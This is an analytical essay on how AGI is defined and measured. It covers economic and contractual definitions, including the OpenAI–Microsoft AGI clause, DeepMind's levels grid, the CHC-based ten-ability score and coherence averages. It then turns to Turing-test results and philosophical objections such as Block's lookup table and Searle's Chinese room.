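GPT-4 answered the seating puzzles perfectly without a complete model of them. Whether a system with gaps like that could count as AGI depends on the definition. The classic definitions of intelligence don't help much, because most of them describe something a system can have to varying degrees, and a definition of AGI also needs a threshold. Nearly every proposed definition of AGI excludes GPT-4, though for quite different reasons, and at least one would also exclude almost all humans.

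### Economically valuable work

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 doesn't meet this definition. The 2023 version answered one prompt at a time and couldn't complete a project on its own, and much paid work, such as nursing or plumbing, is physical.

The wording leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, so a fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters might outperform humans at most of the economically valuable work of that time, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

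OpenAI's own closest measure is GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that these are one-off tasks, which fall well short of a job that someone holds for months. OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, although its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

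### AGI in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the company's technology. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, claimed in a February 2024 lawsuit that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit that June, before any court had ruled on the claim.

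The charter's definition was too vague for a contract. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is easier to check but has little to do with intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

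OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Under the terms OpenAI announced, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models and its share of OpenAI's revenue if the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

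Six months later the companies removed the need for a verdict. Under the terms OpenAI announced in April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments are capped and run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder interpret it as the end of the clause. Brockman confirmed this in September; M.G. Siegler quotes him as describing AGI instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The charter still contains the 2018 definition, though Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Sam Altman published in April put less weight on AGI.

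Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever defines AGI also decides when people can say it has arrived, which can change company valuations and trigger regulation. Under the contract, for example, the company that stood to gain from declaring AGI was for a time also the only one entitled to declare it.

### Levels of performance and breadth

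In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. It classifies systems by how well they perform compared with people and by whether they do so on one narrow kind of task or a wide range. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, which has six levels of performance.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example |
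|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

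Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its competitors at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI. As Aguilera Briones notes, they thought that "Competent AGI" matched most earlier uses of the term, and no public system had reached it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* instead reports that they classed current systems as competent narrow AI, not as AGI at any level. The confusion is understandable, because the scheme also rated the best language models as competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but Competent AGI requires that standard on most cognitive tasks.

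GPT-4's rating on the bar exam depends on the comparison group. In Eric Martínez's re-analysis, GPT-4 scored well above the median July test taker, which would make it Competent, but slightly below the median qualified attorney, which would leave it just short of that level. OpenAI's original figure, the 90th percentile, would have made it an Expert. The scheme specifies "skilled adults", which favours using attorneys as the comparison group, but someone still has to decide who counts as skilled at each task.

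Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks, so someone also has to choose them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, begins to fill this gap with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

### An ordinary person or Einstein

Shane Legg, who worked out the formula for universal intelligence with Marcus Hutter, now uses a much more modest standard. His "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. It mustn't fail at things we would expect almost anyone to do, but it doesn't have to equal the best physicists or novelists. Legg would test a system on a broad set of tasks with known human results. If it passed, he would give a team of people time to look for an ordinary task it couldn't do.

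GPT-4 would soon have failed the second stage, the search for failures. It failed about two-thirds of the ConceptARC grids, lost most of its ability to stack blocks when the actions had unfamiliar names, and couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. This stage also needs the most care, because with enough time a determined team could probably find some ordinary task that any given adult fails. The standard therefore has to allow about as many lapses as people have.

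Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, uses a much stricter definition. He says an AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists. He has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Nobody can give this test to GPT-4, because its training text must have included many explanations of general relativity. The test would require a new model trained only on old documents, and the result would depend on how much the examiners told it. By 1911 Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Asking the model for a theory of gravity that combined those two ideas would give away much of the discovery. In this respect, solving a famous open problem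 in mathematics is less than Hassabis asks for, because someone has already stated what to prove.

A system that passed without such hints would have shown extraordinary ability in physics. Failing would reveal very little, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. As a definition of AGI, the test therefore implies, oddly, that most people lack general intelligence. It is more useful as a test of whether AI can make the deepest kind of discovery.

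### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and try to measure how close a system is to that level. The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory.

CHC theory grew out of a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. If people who do well at one memory test also tend to do well at another, the two tests probably draw on the same ability. Repeating this analysis over many tests produces a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as induction, at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this hierarchy. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total score, and collected tasks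 for the narrow abilities within them.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adapting to unstated rules | 0% | 7% |
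| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
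| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. GPT-5 has the full 10% for mathematics, because the scale stops at what a highly proficient educated adult can do. Even an AI that solves open research problems would score no higher. Later systems can raise their totals only through the other abilities, and the largest gap is in long-term memory.

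In August 2026 the project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that it might earn the point for inferring unstated rules from feedback, which GPT-5 missed. Its memory would be harder to score.

### What GPT-4's zeros mean

A system that has some of an ability but falls well short of an educated adult can score zero on this scale, because each narrow ability is worth between one and six points and the scores are whole numbers. GPT-4 scored zero on all five parts of reasoning. That includes planning, although it solved about a third of the ordinary block-stacking problems, and induction, although it solved a third of ConceptARC.

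The zero for theory of mind is the most doubtful. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and takes it to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the question is whether she is likely to know. In James Strachan's study, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except the one on social blunders, and even there it seemed to understand more than its answers showed. Hendrycks and colleagues may have used harder questions, but a score of zero poorly reflects those results.

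The zero for memory storage is better justified. The tasks include recalling what someone said yesterday or last week and applying a format that a colleague explained a few days ago. GPT-4 couldn't do any of this unless someone supplied the earlier text. GPT-5 also gets zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows a "capability contortion", a strength that developers use to hide a weakness, and suggest that a real long-term memory might work by continually adjusting the model's weights.

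It isn't obvious that they should insist on this. Their tasks test whether a system remembers, not where it keeps the memory, and a system that saves good notes and looks them up, as people do with diaries, could answer many of the sample questions. The stronger objection to saved text is that it becomes slow and unreliable as weeks of material pile up, which a test could measure.

GPT-4's zeros for vision and hearing are for the text-only product of early 2023. OpenAI later released versions that accepted images. The missing senses explain only part of the low total. Without vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that use images or sound, the scale would have 72 points instead of 100, and GPT-4 would score 27 of them, or 37.5%.

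Those 28 points are a problem for the definition. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books. Taken literally, the scale would give her 72% at most. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement to measure the mind rather than its sensors, and much the same reasoning could apply to sight and hearing.

GPT-4's low scores for memory retrieval and speed have simpler explanations. It got none of the four points available for avoiding invented facts, which the researchers test with questions such as how Napoleon won a South African campaign that he never fought. Its three points for speed came from reading, writing and arithmetic, and it got nothing for the other seven tasks, such as drawing circles with a mouse.

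### When strengths can't make up for weaknesses

Adding up ten scores lets a system make up for having no memory by being good at mathematics. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence, because a system without memory or reasoning isn't general however much it knows. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

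where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ as a percentage of full marks, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When $p=1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the $n$th root. When $p=-1$, it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still.

Suppose a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another. Its arithmetic mean is 50%, its geometric mean is $\sqrt{90\times 10}=30\%$, and its harmonic mean is 18%. A system that scores 50% on both abilities gets 50% on all three measures. Fourati's overall measure is the average of $M_p$ over $p$ from −1 to 1.

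| | Ordinary average | $p=0.5$ | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's overall measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati used a figure of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is an artefact of how the calculation handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make the result zero. To keep the formulas working, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends on the number chosen. A number a thousand times larger would still be too small for any test to detect, but it would double the result to about 32%. The overall measure includes this part of the curve, so it is partly affected too.

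The stricter averages also depend heavily on the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0% to 30% of full marks, its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54%. Fourati considers this sensitivity a merit because it draws attention to bottlenecks.

As support, Fourati notes that the overall scores are close to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 got about 6% on another benchmark. But a match between percentages on unrelated scales is weak evidence, and this one depended partly on when the comparison was made. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't test abilities such as remembering things from one week to the next.

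Both ways of combining the ten scores misrepresent a person with severe amnesia. If this person scored zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else, the ordinary average would be 90%, which hides a serious disability. A true geometric mean would be 0%, the same score as something with no abilities at all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the ordinary average, using a similar example, and recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total, which seems the right solution.

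### The weights, and tests made for people

Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that giving each ability a weight of 10% is a choice. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-4 would score 41% and GPT-5 74%. If those three counted for only 5% each, GPT-4 would score 20% and GPT-5 48.5%. GPT-5 stays well ahead either way, so the scale is better for comparing systems than for measuring how far any of them is from AGI.

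A deeper objection is that a test can measure one thing in people and another in a machine, as in McCarthy's example of repeating a string of digits. CHC theory describes how people differ from each other, and psychologists have checked its tests on people. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against memorised answers by advising testers to reword questions or use similar ones. Rewording doesn't help if a system reaches the right answer in a way that people can't, because the score is then weaker evidence of what else the system can do.

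The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea that ability lies on a single scale. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance in some areas with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same area. They still think a system can be generally intelligent, in the sense of achieving many kinds of goals in many environments, but say that expressing this as a single number requires arbitrary choices, of which the weights above are an example.

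They think a mistake on an easy task doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and a high IQ score doesn't show that a system has it. The first claim challenges Legg's test, a search for ordinary tasks that a system can't do. Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. An employer who wants to give a person's job to a system needs to know about every ordinary failure, but a system could fail Legg's test on a few odd tasks and still be more capable than people overall.

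### Do models' scores share a common factor?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks for a counterpart of *g* in AI, treating 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 as the test takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. The analysis finds the single weighted total of the benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. If every model that was better at mathematics was also better at programming and science by a matching amount, this total would account for all the differences.

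For the 19 models with results on all five main benchmarks, a single overall score accounted for 90% of the variation in results. In people, the figure is usually 40% to 60%. On a scale where the weakest of the 19 models scores 0 and the strongest scores 100, GPT-4 scores 58.

Much of this comes from progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, just as older children tend to be taller and know more words. After the paper removes the average improvement per year, the common factor still accounts for 77%. The models also learned from overlapping text, which could make their scores similar even without a shared general ability.

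The "fall" in the title comes from comparing three periods on four benchmarks. The common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. The last group includes models with extra training in reasoning, such as o1, which had a larger lead on some benchmarks than on others. This could plausibly explain the fall, but four models are far too few to establish a trend, as the paper says of its evidence for a second factor. When the paper adds the models one at a time in order of release, the common factor accounts for more than 90% of the variation throughout.

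Abilities may not group together in machines as they do in people. After the common factor is removed, scores on school arithmetic problems correlate with scores on short programming tasks, while scores on competition mathematics correlate with scores on graduate-level science. CHC theory would predict that the two kinds of mathematics group together. This fits the worry that the ten human categories might not suit machines, but the evidence is thin because there are only 19 models and removing a common factor automatically lowers the remaining correlations.

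A strong common factor would not show that any model has broad abilities, because it describes only how models differ. Long-term memory, for example, can't appear in such an analysis while every model scores zero on it, because the scores don't vary. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that a common factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call the result general *achievement*, because the benchmarks largely test what models have learned.

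### Proposals to drop the term

Later definitions of AGI are often narrower than the term's original meaning. According to Melanie Mitchell, the term was meant to revive the hope of AI's founders for machines that could do any work a person can. Hassabis, whom Mitchell quoted in 2024, speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which excludes physical tasks such as clearing a table. OpenAI's charter includes physical work but excludes work that nobody pays for. A system could therefore meet one definition of AGI and fail another.

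Aguilera Briones tested this on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based purely on task performance supported the claim. The Levels of AGI, Hendrycks's ten abilities and Chollet's measure of learning did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the exact verdicts are limited evidence, but more test results alone would not make these definitions agree.

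Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* for giving up AGI as a goal. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because people are good at what evolution prepared them for and don't notice the tasks they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only by comparison with other humans, since an ordinary computer can beat him easily. A definition based on human abilities therefore isn't general, and no system with finite resources could meet one that covers every possible task.

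Hassabis and Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain, like a computer, could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about real brains, but that doesn't show that it's wrong to call human intelligence "general". Most people who use the word mean only that human intelligence is broad, just as a general practitioner treats a broad range of diseases but not all of them.

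Their argument against definitions that cover all possible tasks is also too hasty. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn, but the real world has many. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments for a similar reason, and a system can score on it without being good at everything.

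Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. GPT-4 fails this standard too, because it learned only within a conversation and rarely did better than people at what it learned there. The emphasis on learning improves on the charter and gives researchers something to measure, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't say who should decide which tasks are important.

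## Judging general intelligence from behaviour as a whole

People usually judge whether someone is intelligent by talking to them and seeing how they handle unexpected problems, rather than by applying a definition or a scoring scheme. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that we should judge machines in the same way, from everything they do. This avoids having to choose a list of abilities and weight them. But very different processes can produce the same behaviour, and in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse sensibly with no intelligence at all.

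### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing made the argument from behaviour in 1950. He proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to pass as the human. If the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Some people objected that a machine might pass without really thinking. Turing answered that nobody can observe another person's thinking either, and that people politely assume everyone thinks.

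Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Some later writers took the remaining 30% as a pass mark. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) doubt that Turing meant it as one. They prefer 50%, the point at which interrogators do no better than guessing.

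GPT-4 first took a public version of the test in 2023, in which each interrogator talked to a single partner. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that with the most successful instructions it passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In the 2024 study, a controlled experiment with 500 participants, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, the 1960s program ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. GPT-4's instructions were to play a terse young person who used slang, made occasional spelling mistakes and didn't know too much, especially about mathematics.

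GPT-3.5's result did not differ significantly from GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had done far better on the bar exam, so the test evidently barely detects some large differences in ability. When interrogators explained their verdicts, 43% of their reasons concerned writing style and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning.

Turing's own version is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games in this format. Some models received only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a character to play, again a young person who used slang.

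| AI system | Instructions | Interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | With a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a character to play, interrogators judged it to be human more often than they did the actual humans. They were still often fooled in longer conversations. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that in 15-minute games interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%.

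GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both conditions, so the 37-point difference came from the description of whom to imitate. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA but did no better, so failing the test is poor evidence that a system lacks intelligence. Passing requires more than ELIZA's tricks, but mostly depends on skill at casual conversation. Turing imagined questions from almost any field of human activity, whereas the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

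### The 2023 claim that AGI had arrived

A broader argument from behaviour looks at what systems can do when they aren't pretending to be anyone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that models of GPT-4's generation had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a slow and unreliable machine from 1945 that is now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

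They found the models general in five respects: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages, and the ability to take on a new task from instructions or examples in a prompt. They gave particular weight to the last, because it lets a model attempt tasks that its designers never thought of. Earlier systems could do only the tasks their engineers had trained them for.

The comparison with ENIAC is helpful up to a point. Even a badly built early computer can be general, because it can run any program with enough time and memory. Nothing similar guarantees that a model can carry out every instruction it accepts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, put into words and score. Disguised block-stacking and ConceptARC both meet those conditions, and GPT-4's results on them make the claim hard to accept for 2023.

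Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argue that passing a test should be enough to show AGI, though a critic might also require the system to work in a particular way, for example by manipulating explicit symbols. If the test isn't enough, they say, we should improve it. They accept that an exam is a bad test of a model trained on the same types of question. But they assume that a good enough test could make it unnecessary to ask how a system is built, and Block's machine gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

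### Three tiers of evidence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a similar case using much stronger systems as evidence. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Daily Nous quotes them, we infer other people's understanding from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving rather than "peer inside their heads". No single test is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates.

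Erika Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, describes its three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, problem-solving at the level of a PhD in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

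Chen and colleagues thought that the best language models had reached the expert level. They didn't require the superhuman level for general intelligence, because hardly any people reach it. Nor did they require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike design. They argued that a system doesn't need a body, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. They also argued that it doesn't need to learn quickly, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. The chess example fits McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which is based on what a system can achieve, rather than Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system learns.

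Chen and colleagues add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for language models. This is true, but it is reasonable, because one success reveals much more about a person's other abilities than about a machine's. The same point applied to GPT-4's exam results. Treating people and machines fairly means asking how well the evidence supports the conclusion in each case.

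Other critics objected to the definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article shifts from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias towards humans. An alien that communicated only by radio might be extremely intelligent and still fail to meet their definition, if controlling movement counts as a cognitive task. They could fix this by explicitly excluding such tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in their ten-part scale.

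### The stochastic parrot

In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that put words together based on how words combined in their training text, without reference to meaning. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to read this. The first is that language models produce likely sequences of words. This is true, but it only describes the task and is compatible with almost any mechanism. The second is that they do this by drawing on stored fragments of their training text, which is a claim about the mechanism and could be false.

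Chen and colleagues address the objection that models only recombine patterns from their training data. If that were true, models would fail on problems that are really new. The olympiad results in their expert tier are evidence against this, because olympiads set new problems every year. These results don't show what the models do instead. Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such systems.

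A defender of the objection can say that even a new proof recombines old steps. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among philosophers on Leiter Reports, one contributor holds that language models can only interpolate, or fill gaps between known examples. He or she adds that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too. Another replies that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply. It is clear when there is only one variable. Someone who has measured a plant's height in weeks 1 to 10 interpolates for week 6 and extrapolates for week 20. But a text varies in so many ways at once that almost any new one lies outside the range of earlier examples in some respect, so by that standard language models extrapolate all the time.

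### Block's lookup table

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a team of programmers with unlimited time and money. They list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is unimaginably long but finite, because the number of words is finite and so is the time. The machine uses it as follows:

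1. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B.
2. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types the sentence that follows.
3. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

The replies would be sensible whatever the interrogator typed, and could have a consistent personality if the programmers wrote them all as one person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. But the machine only searches a list. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers, one of whom had already thought of any clever pun it makes.

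Block gives a chess example of the same thing. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other. Jones seems a genius until someone notices the method. Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produced it, since behaviour can merely echo someone else's intelligence.

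The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises this objection to Chen and colleagues in the Daily Nous discussion. He says a large enough table could do any task that uses a keyboard, so the ability to do such tasks can't define intelligence or even serve as a criterion for it. He also denies that asking more of machines than of people is biased. When we infer that a person is intelligent, he argues, we rely on both their behaviour and our knowledge that a human brain produced it, without help from a phone. We reasonably think that other people are doing something similar to what we do. We know that a computer was built by engineers and never grew up or went to school, and we should take that into account.

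Maudlin compares this to telling whether a piece of fruit was grown. A glance is enough in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had worked hard to make imitation fruit and that some of it might be on the shelf. He adds that he would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien that behaved intelligently, because it would presumably have evolved rather than been built by engineers.

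Maudlin is right that a machine's origin is relevant evidence, and testers already treat it that way when they check whether exam questions were in the training text. But origin is only one piece of evidence, and a shopper who suspects an apple is fake can cut it open. Block's conclusion is also narrower than Maudlin's use of it suggests. Block rules out one kind of process but does not require an intelligent machine to resemble people. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked very differently from ours.

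### Could a language model be a lookup table?

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4 can seem like a philosopher's thought experiment come to life. But it can't be Block's machine, because nothing of its size could be. Block supposes, with a figure he calls arbitrary, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

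$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Chinchilla's weights, the only ones in this comparison whose size is public, take up 140 gigabytes, or about $10^{12}$ bits. Storing one reply to each possible opening sentence would take $10^{15}$ entries, roughly 900 for every bit that Chinchilla has. A model a thousand times as large would have about one bit for each opening sentence and nothing left for the rest of the conversation.

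Block anticipated this and answered that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to behave sensibly, since a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. It doesn't help us decide whether an actual system is intelligent, because the table can't have produced that system's behaviour.

Maudlin replies that the size of the table doesn't matter. Once we know that an unintelligent system could behave this way, he says, it is an open question how big such a system must be, and language models show that it can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he set out to establish. The table shows that unlimited memory can replace intelligence. A system with too little memory to store the answers has to work them out somehow, and the thought experiment gives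 no reason to think it could do so without intelligence.

Experiments also count against the idea that language models only retrieve stored answers. *Representation in large language models* describes one in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave an earlier GPT model 60 examples of colours from one part of the spectrum, each consisting of a name and the three numbers that computers use for that colour. The model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers paired names and numbers at random. When they instead rotated the whole system, so that every name had the wrong numbers but similar colours stayed close together, the model scored 36%. It could hardly have encountered these pairs before, so it must have used the relations between colours, although it was still wrong most of the time.

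Networks can also switch methods during training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites a study of a network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network first memorised the training answers. With more training it developed a general method, and then it lost the memorised answers.

A looser kind of table could retrieve the answer stored for a *similar* input. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of an English-French translator that sorts words by their pairs of letters. The translator has never seen "kitty", but the word shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator correctly answers *chaton*. The paper argues that such a system still represents letter pairs, so it isn't an alternative to the view that language models represent features of their input.

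That reply is correct about representation but doesn't establish intelligence. The same translator would probably render "kitchen" as *chaton* too, because it shares "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten". A system can generalise from a resemblance that is irrelevant to the problem. Block similarly suggested that a machine with a modest stock of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people in a Turing test, since people get bored and misread things.

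We should therefore judge a system by how far its methods keep working when problems no longer resemble familiar ones. GPT-4 seems to make the kitchen mistake in block-stacking, where its performance fell sharply when the researchers renamed the actions, but not in base-9 addition, where its accuracy recovered to 88.4% after a few worked examples. Block himself allows that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it. So the lookup table refutes a definition of intelligence as behaviour, but it isn't a reason to deny intelligence to a system that generalises well.

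Block has another case that avoids the problem of memory. A computer simulates all the particles in your body and uses the result to control what a robot types. The computer stores no answers and would respond to anything as you would. Block thinks it arguably isn't intelligent, because it only calculates the paths of particles. This case is much less convincing than the table. The simulation would reproduce every step by which your brain reaches a conclusion, so it is hard to see what part of your reasoning would be missing.

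### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle had published a related argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to write in reply, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. His answers look to a Chinese speaker outside like those of a native speaker, but he understands none of the Chinese. The man does everything that a computer running the same program would do, so Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for a computer to understand language.

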